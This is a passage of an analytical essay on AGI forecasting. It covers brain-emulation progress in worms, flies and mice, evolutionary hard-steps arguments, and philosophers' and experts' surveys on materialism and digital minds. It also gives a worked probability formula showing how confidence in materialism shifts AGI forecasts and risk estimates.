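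Nobody knows whether the brain has a cut-off, a level of detail below which an emulation could ignore what happens. The thought experiment in which chips replace neurons assumes that the cut-off lies at the level of whole cells. Jaeger, who objects that uploading leaves out the brain's chemical and mechanical activity, would expect it to be much lower, if one exists. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation would be infeasible without a cut-off, and they list eleven possible levels, from large functional modules down to quantum interactions. In an informal poll, most of the workshop's participants thought the right level was somewhere between networks of firing neurons and the concentrations of chemicals inside cells. Two thought a coarser model might do, and two thought that early emulations might have to include the states and positions of protein complexes.

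A more detailed brain model needs far more computing power, but a coarser one needs more understanding, because engineers have to know what each larger part contributes. Chirimuuta's argument about practical medium independence amounts to doubt that any model can be detailed enough to work without needing too much computing power to run.

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish a model that has the full range of human behaviour and learning from one that also keeps a particular person's memories and skills. The first would be enough for AGI.

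### The New Atlantis critique

In 2009 IBM researchers announced a simulation on the scale of a cat's brain, and some journalists reported that it matched a cat's brainpower. Ari Schulman, writing in The New Atlantis, used the episode to question the premises of emulation. He argued that the whole project assumes that the mind is a computer, and that its supporters therefore have to answer four questions:

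1. What is the mind's program?
2. In what set of basic instructions is that program written?
3. Which structure in the brain carries out those instructions?
4. Which physical properties of the brain can a simulation leave out?

The IBM team treated the neuron as the basic unit and ignored nearly everything inside it, without justifying the omission. Schulman pointed out that the team could have simplified the neurons further, simulated more of them, and announced a "human-scale" simulation that would have meant just as little.

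Schulman's first two questions are less of a problem than he suggests. Engineers can simulate a jet engine, which doesn't run a program, by calculating how its parts affect one another. Sandberg and Bostrom propose to simulate the brain in the same way, so they don't need an account of the mind's program. The fourth question is the problem of scale separation again, and Schulman was right that nobody had answered it. He thought small errors in modelling each neuron might cancel out, or might build up into very different behaviour, as they do when a computer's processor regularly malfunctions.

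The physicist Mark Gubrud, who had coined "artificial general intelligence", replied in the comments that a digital computer making one error in a thousand would crash immediately, whereas the brain works even though its neurons are probably less reliable than that. This is a good reason to think that brains tolerate random errors, but a weaker reason to think they tolerate systematic ones, such as a simulation leaving out a chemical that every neuron responds to. Schulman accepted that very precise models of neurons were probably unnecessary, and said it was an open question whether a computer could simulate the mind. Gubrud thought it very doubtful that anyone would ever build an exact copy of a particular brain, but expected AI to match human behaviour without one.

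### Worms, flies and mice

Scientists have since learned a lot about how brains are wired. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews progress on the animals neuroscientists study most. Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains* reports that a consortium of 127 institutions produced the map of the fly brain's wiring.

| Brain | Neurons | Wiring mapped | What models can do |
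|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* worm | 302 | all of it, by 1986 | crawl and respond to simple stimuli |
| Fruit fly | over 140,000 | whole brain, in 2024 | predict which circuits control feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | about 70 million | 0.2% of the brain, in 2025 | imitate pieces of cortex, with much of the wiring inferred |
| Human | about 10¹¹ | about 0.00007% of the brain | run at nearly full scale, with very simplified neurons |

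The mouse sample is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million connections. Software found the connections, and people have checked only a small fraction of the neurons.

The worm shows why a wiring diagram is not enough to emulate a brain. Its first map took about fifteen years and combined sections from five animals. It showed which neurons connect, but not how each one responds to a signal. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues used light to activate individual neurons in living worms and recorded the effects on others, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often travelled differently from the map's predictions, because neurons also influence one another by releasing chemicals outside their direct connections. Carlsmith may still be right that modelling these chemicals takes little computing, but a modeller has to know which neurons release them and which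 respond.

OpenWorm, a collaborative project that began in 2011, has produced a simulated worm that can crawl. In the version its developers described in 2018, the neurons sent signals to the body but received no sensory feedback. A newer model, BAAIWorm, added basic responses to the surroundings and a realistic zigzag movement. A real worm can also learn to avoid a smell that it associates with harm. Asterisk reasonably proposes that a successful simulation should react to a poke as a real worm does and should not drift further from normal worm behaviour over time, but no model meets this standard yet.

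The lack of a faithful worm emulation after forty years is weaker evidence against feasibility than it seems. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and the tools for activating and recording many neurons at once are fairly new. Results from the fly are more encouraging, because models of its brain make some correct predictions despite leaving out most of its slower chemical signalling. A model can therefore reproduce at least some behaviour without much of the brain's detail.

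The cost of mapping brains has fallen quickly. Mapping the worm cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, while recent work on zebrafish larvae cost about $100 per neuron. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million. Paying people to correct the software's mistakes would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion, or $100 to $300 per neuron. At $100 per neuron, mapping the 10¹¹ neurons in a human brain would cost $10 trillion. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), the cost could approach $1 per neuron by 2030, which would lower the total to $100 billion. That depends on software taking over nearly all the checking.

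Recording what neurons do is harder than mapping them, because researchers can slice and photograph a dead brain slowly but must record a living one while it works. Nobody has yet recorded every neuron in any animal's brain at once precisely enough to see each spike. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*, a summary posted in January 2026, judges that researchers could plausibly do this within a few years for animals with fewer than a million neurons. For mammals, Zanichelli and colleagues expect it to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future.

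Emulating a human brain therefore requires a way to infer what a neuron does from its shape, connections and molecules, and nobody has a reliable one. The lack of such a method is the largest gap in Chalmers's second premise. Zanichelli and colleagues suggest first collecting complete data on worms, fish larvae and flies, then removing details from the models to see which ones matter. Such experiments would test scale separation directly, at least for small brains.

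Faster chips alone would not make brain emulation possible. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simple model of a mouse brain needs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which a single modern chip can supply, although the model needs several times more memory than one chip has. The falling price of computation, which Kurzweil used to predict when human-level AI would arrive, is therefore a poor guide to when emulation will arrive. Sandberg and Bostrom thought one could calculate the earliest date at which emulation at each level of detail would be affordable, but a forecast also requires knowing which level is enough. They also warned that AI built in some other way might come first. If it does, emulation will not have affected when AGI arrives.

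### What evolution adds

Chalmers also argues from evolution, which produced human-level intelligence without any intelligence or planning. People can plan, so they should be able to produce it too, and much faster. Moravec made the same argument in the 1970s with a comparison to flight, which birds, bats and insects had all achieved before people did.

Evolution provides evidence that materialism alone does not. A materialist could believe that intelligence is physical but that hardly any arrangements of matter produce it, so nobody will ever find another one. But evolution found one by blind search, so the search may not be so hard. How strong this argument is depends on whether evolution was likely to succeed or just very lucky.

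Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that our own existence doesn't by itself show whether intelligence evolves easily or only rarely. In a universe with a trillion planets suitable for life, intelligent life might evolve on all of them, or on only one in a billion, which would still give a thousand civilisations. In either case, a biologist who studied her own ancestors would find that evolution had produced intelligence on her planet, because otherwise she wouldn't be there to look. This is called an observation selection effect. An engineer who tried to repeat the process, however, would have excellent prospects in the first case and almost none in the second.

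Philosophers disagree about what the biologist should conclude. Suppose she starts by considering the two universes equally likely. According to the self-sampling assumption, she should reason as if she were a random member of all the observers there are. In both universes every observer comes from a planet where intelligence evolved, so her discovery leaves the odds at 1 to 1. The self-indication assumption adds that her existence is itself evidence for there being many observers. The first universe has 10¹² civilisations and the second 10³, so if civilisations are equally large, the odds become

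10¹² / 10³ = 10⁹ to 1

in favour of the first.

The self-indication assumption would rescue the evolutionary argument, but Shulman and Bostrom note that anyone who accepts it and thinks there is even a tiny chance that infinitely many observers like us exist must become certain that they do. It seems unwise to base a forecast about engineering on a principle with that consequence, and better to consider what the evidence shows without it.

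### Octopuses, crows and elephants

The observer selection effect guarantees that observers will find intelligence among their own ancestors, but not that they will find clever animals on other branches of the family tree. Suppose an ability evolves on 1 per cent of inhabited planets under one theory and on all of them under another. Finding it outside our own line then favours the second theory by 100 to 1.

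The last common ancestor of people and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses later evolved good memories and tool use. Crows separated from our line about 300 million years ago, and one called Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants separated about 100 million years ago and may be comparable in intelligence to the non-human great apes. Complex learning and tool use therefore evolved several times, so their evolution from a simple nervous system was probably not a freak event.

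Shulman's slides list three ways to interpret this. One is that human-level intelligence is fairly easy to evolve. Another is that the step from crows or chimpanzees to people is the hard one. The third is that the wormlike ancestor already had an unusually good basic design, which all its descendants inherited, so the unlikely step came earlier. We cannot determine which is right from the animals alone. The lack of a second species with human-level intelligence doesn't settle it either, because the first species to develop technology may prevent another from evolving.

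The timing of evolution provides a little more evidence. Suppose that intelligence required *n* hard steps in a fixed order, each so unlikely that it would usually take longer than the whole period in which a planet can support life. The chance of completing them all within a time *t* is then roughly proportional to *t*ⁿ. Intelligence appeared on Earth after about four-fifths of its habitable period. Among planets where it appears at all, the share on which it appears that early or earlier is therefore

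(4/5)ⁿ.

For seven steps this is about 21 per cent, and for fifty about one in 70,000. Our timing therefore suggests a handful of hard steps at most. Under the same model, it is unlikely that more than one occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. But even a few hard steps can make intelligence extremely rare. The physicist Brandon Carter argued that it probably is, because it would be a coincidence if evolution normally took about as long as a planet stays habitable.

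Which evolutionary steps were improbable matters to engineers. If the improbable step was the origin of life, they can ignore it, because their machines run on electricity and don't have to evolve a metabolism. If it was the first neuron, they may have to reproduce whatever made that step improbable. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evidence should make us somewhat more confident that human-level AI is feasible, which seems right because the evidence counts against several ways the problem could have been extremely hard.

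### From evolution to engineers

Even if evolution was not especially lucky, it had enormous resources. Shulman and Bostrom consider copying its method by letting simulated creatures compete and reproduce on a computer. They estimate that the world's insects have about 10²⁴ neurons, multiply by ten to cover other animals, and assume that this total of 10²⁵ was alive throughout a billion years. A simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP/s, so repeating all this in one year would take

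10²⁵ × 10³ × 10⁹ = 10³⁷ FLOP/s.

Over the year, this comes to about 3,000 times the computation in Cotra's evolution anchor, partly because Shulman and Bostrom deliberately chose high figures. When they wrote, the fastest supercomputer ran at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. If computers kept becoming ten times more powerful every 6.7 years, the recent rate at the time, they would take about 140 years to reach the required speed.

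Engineers would not have to repeat all of evolution's search to produce intelligence. Much of natural selection acted on other traits, such as resistance to parasites, and it often favoured creatures that needed less food over more intelligent ones. A search aimed at intelligence could be far more efficient, but Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether it would reduce the computation required by a factor of 10⁵, 10¹⁰ or 10²⁵. At the rate of growth in computing power they used, the difference between the smallest and largest of these reductions is equivalent to 134 years of growth.

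The alternative is that engineers will find a cleverer method than evolution's. Shulman and Bostrom point out that this assumes optimism about engineers, which has to rest on evidence outside the evolutionary argument. Evolution also made cells that repair and copy themselves, and nobody has yet built one from simple chemicals. Moravec's example of flight shows how little the argument helps to predict a date. People could see birds flying in 500 BC as clearly as in 1903, when the Wright brothers flew the first successful powered aeroplane. Studying engines, which had only recently become light enough for flight, would have been a better way to predict that year.

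## How much does a view of the mind change a forecast?

About half of academic philosophers accept materialism and fewer reject it, but their opinions about machines depend only loosely on which view they hold. Forecasters rarely mention materialism. Its effect on a forecast depends mostly on what a person thinks would follow if it were false.

### What philosophers believe

The figure of 52 per cent that Masley cites comes from a survey that David Bourget and David Chalmers began in late 2020 and reported in *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023). They invited 7,685 philosophers, most of them in English-speaking countries, to answer up to 100 questions, and 1,785 completed the survey. About 1,000 people answered the questions on machines.

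| Question | Yes | No | Other or no firm view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the mind physical? | 51.9% | 32.1% | 15.9% |
| Does the Chinese room understand Chinese? | 17.8% | 67.1% | 14.9% |
| Will some future AI systems be conscious? | 39.2% | 26.8% | 34.0% |
| Would you survive if a digital emulation replaced your brain? | 27.5% | 54.2% | 18.4% |

"Yes" and "no" include people who only leaned that way. Functionalism was the most common answer to a separate question about theories of consciousness, with 33.0 per cent, followed by dualism with 22.0, the identity theory with 13.3 and panpsychism with 7.5. Conscience and Consciousness' *Materialism Remains the Majority View…But Only Just!* (2021) uses these answers to estimate that about three-quarters of the non-physicalists are dualists and one-quarter panpsychists.

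The table shows that many physicalists must side with Searle about the Chinese room. If 51.9 per cent accept physicalism and 67.1 per cent deny that the room understands, the two groups have to overlap by at least

51.9 + 67.1 − 100 = 19 per cent.

At least 19 per cent of respondents are physicalists who side with Searle, which is more than a third of all the physicalists. This assumes that the smaller group who answered the second question resembled the whole. The true overlap is probably larger, because it would be as low as 19 per cent only if everyone who isn't a physicalist also sided with Searle.

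Bourget and Chalmers also calculated correlations between answers, scoring each answer from −2 for rejecting a view to 2 for accepting it. Physicalists tended to be functionalists (0.45), and dualists tended to deny that the Chinese room understands (−0.35). People who expected conscious AI tended to think they would survive an upload (0.36). These correlations are moderate, since a correlation of 0.35 means that one answer accounts for about 12 per cent of the variation in the other.

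Physicalism's correlations with views on the Chinese room and conscious AI are probably weaker than 0.35, because neither appears in the published list of the strongest correlations, which stops at that value. Physicalism is much more closely connected with disbelief in God (its correlation with theism is −0.52). A philosopher's view on mind uploading is a better guide to whether they think a machine could be conscious than their view on materialism.

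Forecasters may find conscious machines more plausible than philosophers do. Before the PhilPapers survey, Pablo (2019), in *PhilPapers survey mini-series*, asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus to predict what percentage of philosophers would say that some future AI systems will be conscious. The 59 participants collectively predicted 52.7 per cent, over 13 points too high. They may have assumed that philosophers would agree with them, or they may have misjudged how many would decline to give a firm answer.

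These answers date from two years before ChatGPT, and philosophers may have changed their minds about machines since then. Their views on materialism seem less likely to have shifted. Among people who answered both the 2009 and 2020 surveys, support for physicalism changed by less than two percentage points.

### What experts expect of conscious machines

In February and March 2025, Caviola and Saad asked a more specialised group of 67 people when digital minds might arrive (*Futures with Digital Minds*, 2025). The group included philosophers, AI researchers, professional forecasters and specialists in digital minds. The survey defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and asked only about those with at least roughly a human's capacity for welfare.

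The median expert gave a 90 per cent chance that digital minds are possible in principle and a 73 per cent chance that someone will create one. The median estimates that one would exist were 20 per cent by 2030, 50 per cent by 2050 and 65 per cent by 2100. Experts who thought digital minds possible often pointed to the link between experience and functional organisation, and some cited the argument about gradually replacing neurons. Sceptics answered that experience might need a biological material, or that computation of any form might not be enough for it.

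Theories of mind should matter most to the question of whether a computer can have experiences, but even there they account for only a small part of the uncertainty about dates. If the median expert became certain that digital minds were possible and changed nothing else, their estimate of the chance of one by 2050 would rise from 50 per cent to 50/0.9, or about 56 per cent. The other 44 points would reflect doubts about whether anyone will build one in time. The experts mentioned regulation, technical difficulty and, most often, the risk that a catastrophe would come first.

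The kind of expert made a bigger difference. For 2040, the median was 50 per cent among specialists in AI research and policy but 15 per cent among professional forecasters. Only seven forecasters took part, so their figure is not very reliable. Caviola and Saad also warn that people who find digital minds plausible were probably overrepresented in the sample. A group with more sceptics about computer consciousness would have put the chance that digital minds are possible below 90 per cent, and that doubt would have affected the forecast more.

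Caviola and Saad also asked whether the first digital mind would arrive before AGI, which they defined as a system that matches or outperforms people at almost all economically valuable tasks. Eighty-nine per cent of the experts thought this unlikely. Their answer could mean that they expect machines to reach human-level performance without experience, or that they expect the first AGI to be the first digital mind. Caviola and Saad suggest that many people were more confident that AGI would come soon.

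To test directly whether materialism influences forecasts, researchers would have to ask the same people what they think the mind is and when they expect AGI. Bourget and Chalmers asked about the mind but not about AGI, and Caviola and Saad's survey on the timing of conscious machines didn't cover materialism. These results therefore can't show whether dualists expect AGI later than materialists do.

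### Forecasts that never mention the mind

Surveys about AGI usually don't include questions about the nature of the mind, but some of the answers allow for doubts about it. In one of the best-known surveys, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked 170 people, mostly AI researchers, when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Participants gave the years by which they thought the chance of this would reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent. The medians were 2022, 2040 and 2075.

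Participants could also answer "never". Two did so for the 10 per cent level, seven for 50 per cent and 28 for 90 per cent. The 28 gave more than a 10 per cent chance that machines would never reach human level, so their confidence could never reach 90 per cent. Someone who is 85 per cent sure that the mind is physical, and who thinks AGI is impossible otherwise, would have to give this answer even if she expected AGI within twenty years.

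Müller and Bostrom told participants to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so fear of a catastrophe should explain few of the "never" answers. But they didn't ask participants why they answered "never", and some might have thought the problem too hard for people to solve or expected governments to ban the work.

The medians also leave out the "never" answers. Counting them as extremely late dates would barely affect the median for the 50 per cent level, where only seven people gave that answer. For the 90 per cent level, the median would move from halfway through the 142 named years to about 60 per cent of the way through, and would probably be later than 2075. Doubts about whether AGI is possible therefore have the most effect on the dates by which people become nearly certain of it.

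*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) also separates the question of whether AGI will arrive from the question of when. Its demanding definition of AGI requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert date is 2050, but this assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave only an 80 per cent chance. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore roughly 40 per cent.

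This also limits how much materialism could matter to the panel's forecast. If the missing 20 per cent came entirely from doubts about whether the mind is physical, removing those doubts would raise the figure for 2050 from 40 to 50 per cent. The real effect must be smaller, because the 20 per cent also covers wars, bans, technical failure and AGI that arrives after 2100.

Forecasts based on trends make the assumption in a different place. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that this length had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, and about every 89 days since 2024. In May, METR estimated the length for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and said that its current tasks could not reliably measure anything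 longer.

If the length is *h* now and doubles every *d* days, the time needed to reach a longer length *H* is

*d* × log₂(*H*/*h*).

A person works about 2,000 hours a year. Getting from 16 hours to 2,000 takes about seven doublings, or 1.7 years at the faster rate and 3.7 years at the slower one. Some people would count a machine that could do a year's work unaided as an AGI.

This calculation doesn't mention the mind, but it assumes that today's methods can produce every ability that longer tasks need. Someone who thinks that planning a year's research takes an immaterial intellect should expect the trend to flatten before it reaches tasks of that length, and so should a materialist who thinks that it takes a kind of lasting memory that language models lack. The tasks also come mostly from software work, so the trend alone cannot show that machines will improve as quickly at other work,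 such as running a school. A view of the mind would affect the forecast by changing the estimated chance that the trend stops, which also depends on many things unrelated to philosophy.

### Putting materialism into the calculation

A forecaster can state the effect of materialism exactly by estimating four quantities:

- *m* is how confident she is that materialism is true.
- *f*₁ is the chance that AGI is feasible if materialism is true.
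- *f*₀ is the chance that AGI is feasible if materialism is false.
- *t* is the chance that AGI arrives by year *T* if it is feasible.

Materialism is either true or false, so the overall chance that AGI is feasible is the average of *f*₁ and *f*₀, weighted by her confidence in each case. Multiplying by *t* gives the forecast:

P(AGI by *T*) = *t*[*m* *f*₁ + (1 − *m*) *f*₀].

Take a forecaster who sets *m* at 0.52, the share of philosophers who accept physicalism. She sets *f*₁ at 0.9, *f*₀ at 0.6 and *t* at 0.5. Her forecast is

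0.5 × [(0.52 × 0.9) + (0.48 × 0.6)] = 0.38.

If an argument then persuades her that materialism is 95 per cent likely, her forecast rises to only 0.44. The table compares this with two other cases.

| What changes | What she holds fixed | Forecast before | Forecast after |
|---|---|---|---|
| *m* rises from 0.52 to 0.95 | *t* = 0.5, *f*₁ = 0.9, *f*₀ = 0.6 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| *m* rises from 0.52 to 0.95 | *t* = 0.5, *f*₁ = 0.9, *f*₀ = 0 | 0.23 | 0.43 |
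| *t* rises from 0.3 to 0.7 | *m* = 0.52, *f*₁ = 0.9, *f*₀ = 0.6 | 0.23 | 0.53 |

All these inputs are illustrative, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. A change in *m* moves the forecast by

*t* × (*f*₁ − *f*₀) × (change in *m*).

Confidence in materialism therefore affects a forecast only to the extent that *f*₁ and *f*₀ differ. The difference is large for a person who thinks AGI would be impossible if materialism were false, and her forecast nearly doubles when she becomes a confident materialist. A person who thinks the two chances are equal can ignore the question.

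The value of *f*₀ is thus the main point of dispute, and zero is hard to defend. It would mean that every alternative to materialism rules out AGI, whereas dualists who accept causal closure can expect it, and most panpsychists have little reason to give it a lower chance than materialists do. Suppose that a quarter of the probability of non-materialism goes to panpsychism, with a 0.9 chance that AGI is feasible, and the rest to dualism, with a chance of 0.5. The average is

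(0.25 × 0.9) + (0.75 × 0.5) = 0.6.

Even if dualism ruled AGI out completely, *f*₀ would still be about 0.23.

A materialist may also have a low *f*₁. For Landgrebe and Smith, *m* is 1 and *f*₁ is 0, so the forecast is zero. Chalmers rejects materialism but expects human-level AI. If someone thought AGI was more likely to be feasible under dualism, becoming a materialist would lower her forecast.

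The effect also depends on how far away the forecast date is. In the first row of the table, the change in *m* added about 6 points. The same change adds about 1 point for a date so near that *t* is 0.1, and 12 points for a date so distant that *t* is 0.95. Doubts about materialism should therefore affect a forecast for 2100 more than one for 2030.

The formula also shows how much a date would shift. With *f*₀ at 0.6, the forecaster with *m* at 0.52 reaches even odds when *t* reaches 0.66, and the one with *m* at 0.95 does so when *t* reaches 0.56. If *t* grows by two percentage points a year, their even-odds years are about five years apart. With *f*₀ at zero, the first forecaster's total can never exceed 0.47, so only the second has an even-odds year.

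Evidence from machines makes *m* matter less over time. Suppose that some achievement, such as proving an original theorem, is three times as likely if AGI is feasible as it is otherwise. A forecaster who sees it should multiply the odds of feasibility by three under either view of the mind. An *f*₁ of 0.9 then becomes 0.96, and an *f*₀ of 0.6 becomes 0.82. The gap between them falls from 0.30 to about 0.15, so a change in *m* has about half as much effect as before. If *f*₀ starts at exactly zero, no achievement can raise it.

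The formula could understate the effect of materialism because it uses the same *t* in both cases. If engineers had to reproduce some nonphysical process, AGI would probably take longer even if it was feasible. A forecaster who believes this can use a smaller *t* for the second case.

### The same view of the mind, different dates

People who agree that minds are physical disagree widely about when AGI will arrive. The physicist David Deutsch is sure that AGI is possible, but in his 2012 essay *Creative Blocks* he wrote that the field had made no progress towards it in sixty years. He thinks that people create knowledge by guessing at explanations and criticising them, and that nobody can program this ability until someone understands it, which would take a philosophical advance. He allowed that a single idea might be enough, but he gives no date because he holds that nobody can predict the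 growth of knowledge.

The AI researcher Yann LeCun has often said that machines will eventually surpass people in every area where people are intelligent. But he thinks most of the industry is using the wrong method. Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026) quotes him as calling large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He wants systems that learn how the physical world behaves, partly by watching it, because text leaves out much of what a child knows about moving objects.

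Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, expects AGI much sooner. He led the writing of *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research within about two years. At the time, he gave even odds of AGI by 2028. By November 2025, without changing his view of the mind, he had moved that date to around 2030 because progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario.

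None of the three doubts that a machine could think, so they differ mainly over *t*. Suppose two people are certain of materialism and both set *f*₁ at 0.95. One thinks today's methods will probably succeed and sets *t* for 2035 at 0.8, which gives a forecast of 76 per cent. The other thinks researchers still lack a basic idea and sets *t* at 0.1, which gives a forecast of under 10 per cent. Arguing about dualism would not bring them closer, but they could settle much of their disagreement by watching whether language models learn to work for months without help.

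For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people, half worried about AI and half sceptical of the danger. The worried group put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent. Yet both groups thought that AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically important cognitive work by then. They disagreed mostly about how such systems would behave and how well society would respond.

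### Does doubt about materialism make AI less dangerous?

An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum claims that a view of the mind should also affect estimates of risk. Phi/AI, a magazine about philosophy and AI, published it in response to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. According to the essay, their prediction makes sense if the universe is lifeless and contains nothing to protect us, but people who take that for granted are assuming physicalism without examining it.

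The essay then imagines the same AI in three other kinds of world. One follows traditional Christian cosmology, another is a simulation that someone controls, and the third follows a form of cosmopsychism, the view that the universe as a whole has a mind. The essay argues that human extinction is less likely in all three because some "higher influence" might prevent it. It concludes that anyone who has considered only physicalism should lower their estimate of the risk, since these other views might be true.

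This is a claim about what happens after people build a dangerous AI, so it doesn't bear on whether AGI is feasible. Its logic resembles that of the formula. If *d*₁ is the chance of catastrophe under physicalism and *d*₀ the chance otherwise, the overall chance is

*m* *d*₁ + (1 − *m*) *d*₀.

Doubt about physicalism lowers this if *d*₀ is smaller than *d*₁. It is sensible to check whether an assumption changes the answer.

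But the three examples do not show that *d*₀ is smaller overall, because all three are worlds that might contain a protector, and most alternatives to physicalism don't include one. Property dualism and panpsychism, for example, give no reason to expect help against a hostile machine. A controlled simulation is compatible with physicalism, since the people running it could be physical. A possible protector also doesn't guarantee that the world will last, since the people running a simulation might switch it off, and many Christians expect the world to end.

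A rough calculation shows how little the argument changes the estimate. Suppose that *m* is 0.52, that a quarter of the remaining probability goes to worlds with a protector, and that the protector would prevent half of all AI catastrophes. The risk then falls by

0.48 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.06,

or 6 per cent of its original value. An estimate of 50 per cent would become 47. A believer who is sure that God will not let humanity die out could reasonably make a much larger reduction, but her reason would be that particular belief about God. Doubt about physicalism would not be enough.

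History offers little evidence of a protector. Nothing stopped the Black Death from killing perhaps a third of Europe's population. That is consistent with a protector who acts only to prevent complete extinction, but also with there being no protector. Belief in a protector would also reduce the estimated danger from nuclear war and engineered diseases, so it gives no special reason to worry less about AI.

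Bourget and Chalmers found no decline in philosophers' support for physicalism, although the essay also presents it as falling and cites the 52 per cent figure from 2020. The 2020 survey covered a broader group than the 2009 one, so they compared similar departments, where support rose slightly, from 56.5 to 57.4 per cent. The essay has better evidence about the general public. It cites a finding that 81 per cent of Americans believe in something spiritual beyond the natural world, which suggests that many people outside philosophy would choose a lower *m*. They could still reasonably choose a high *f*₀, since someone who believes in a spiritual world can consistently think that office work does not require a soul.
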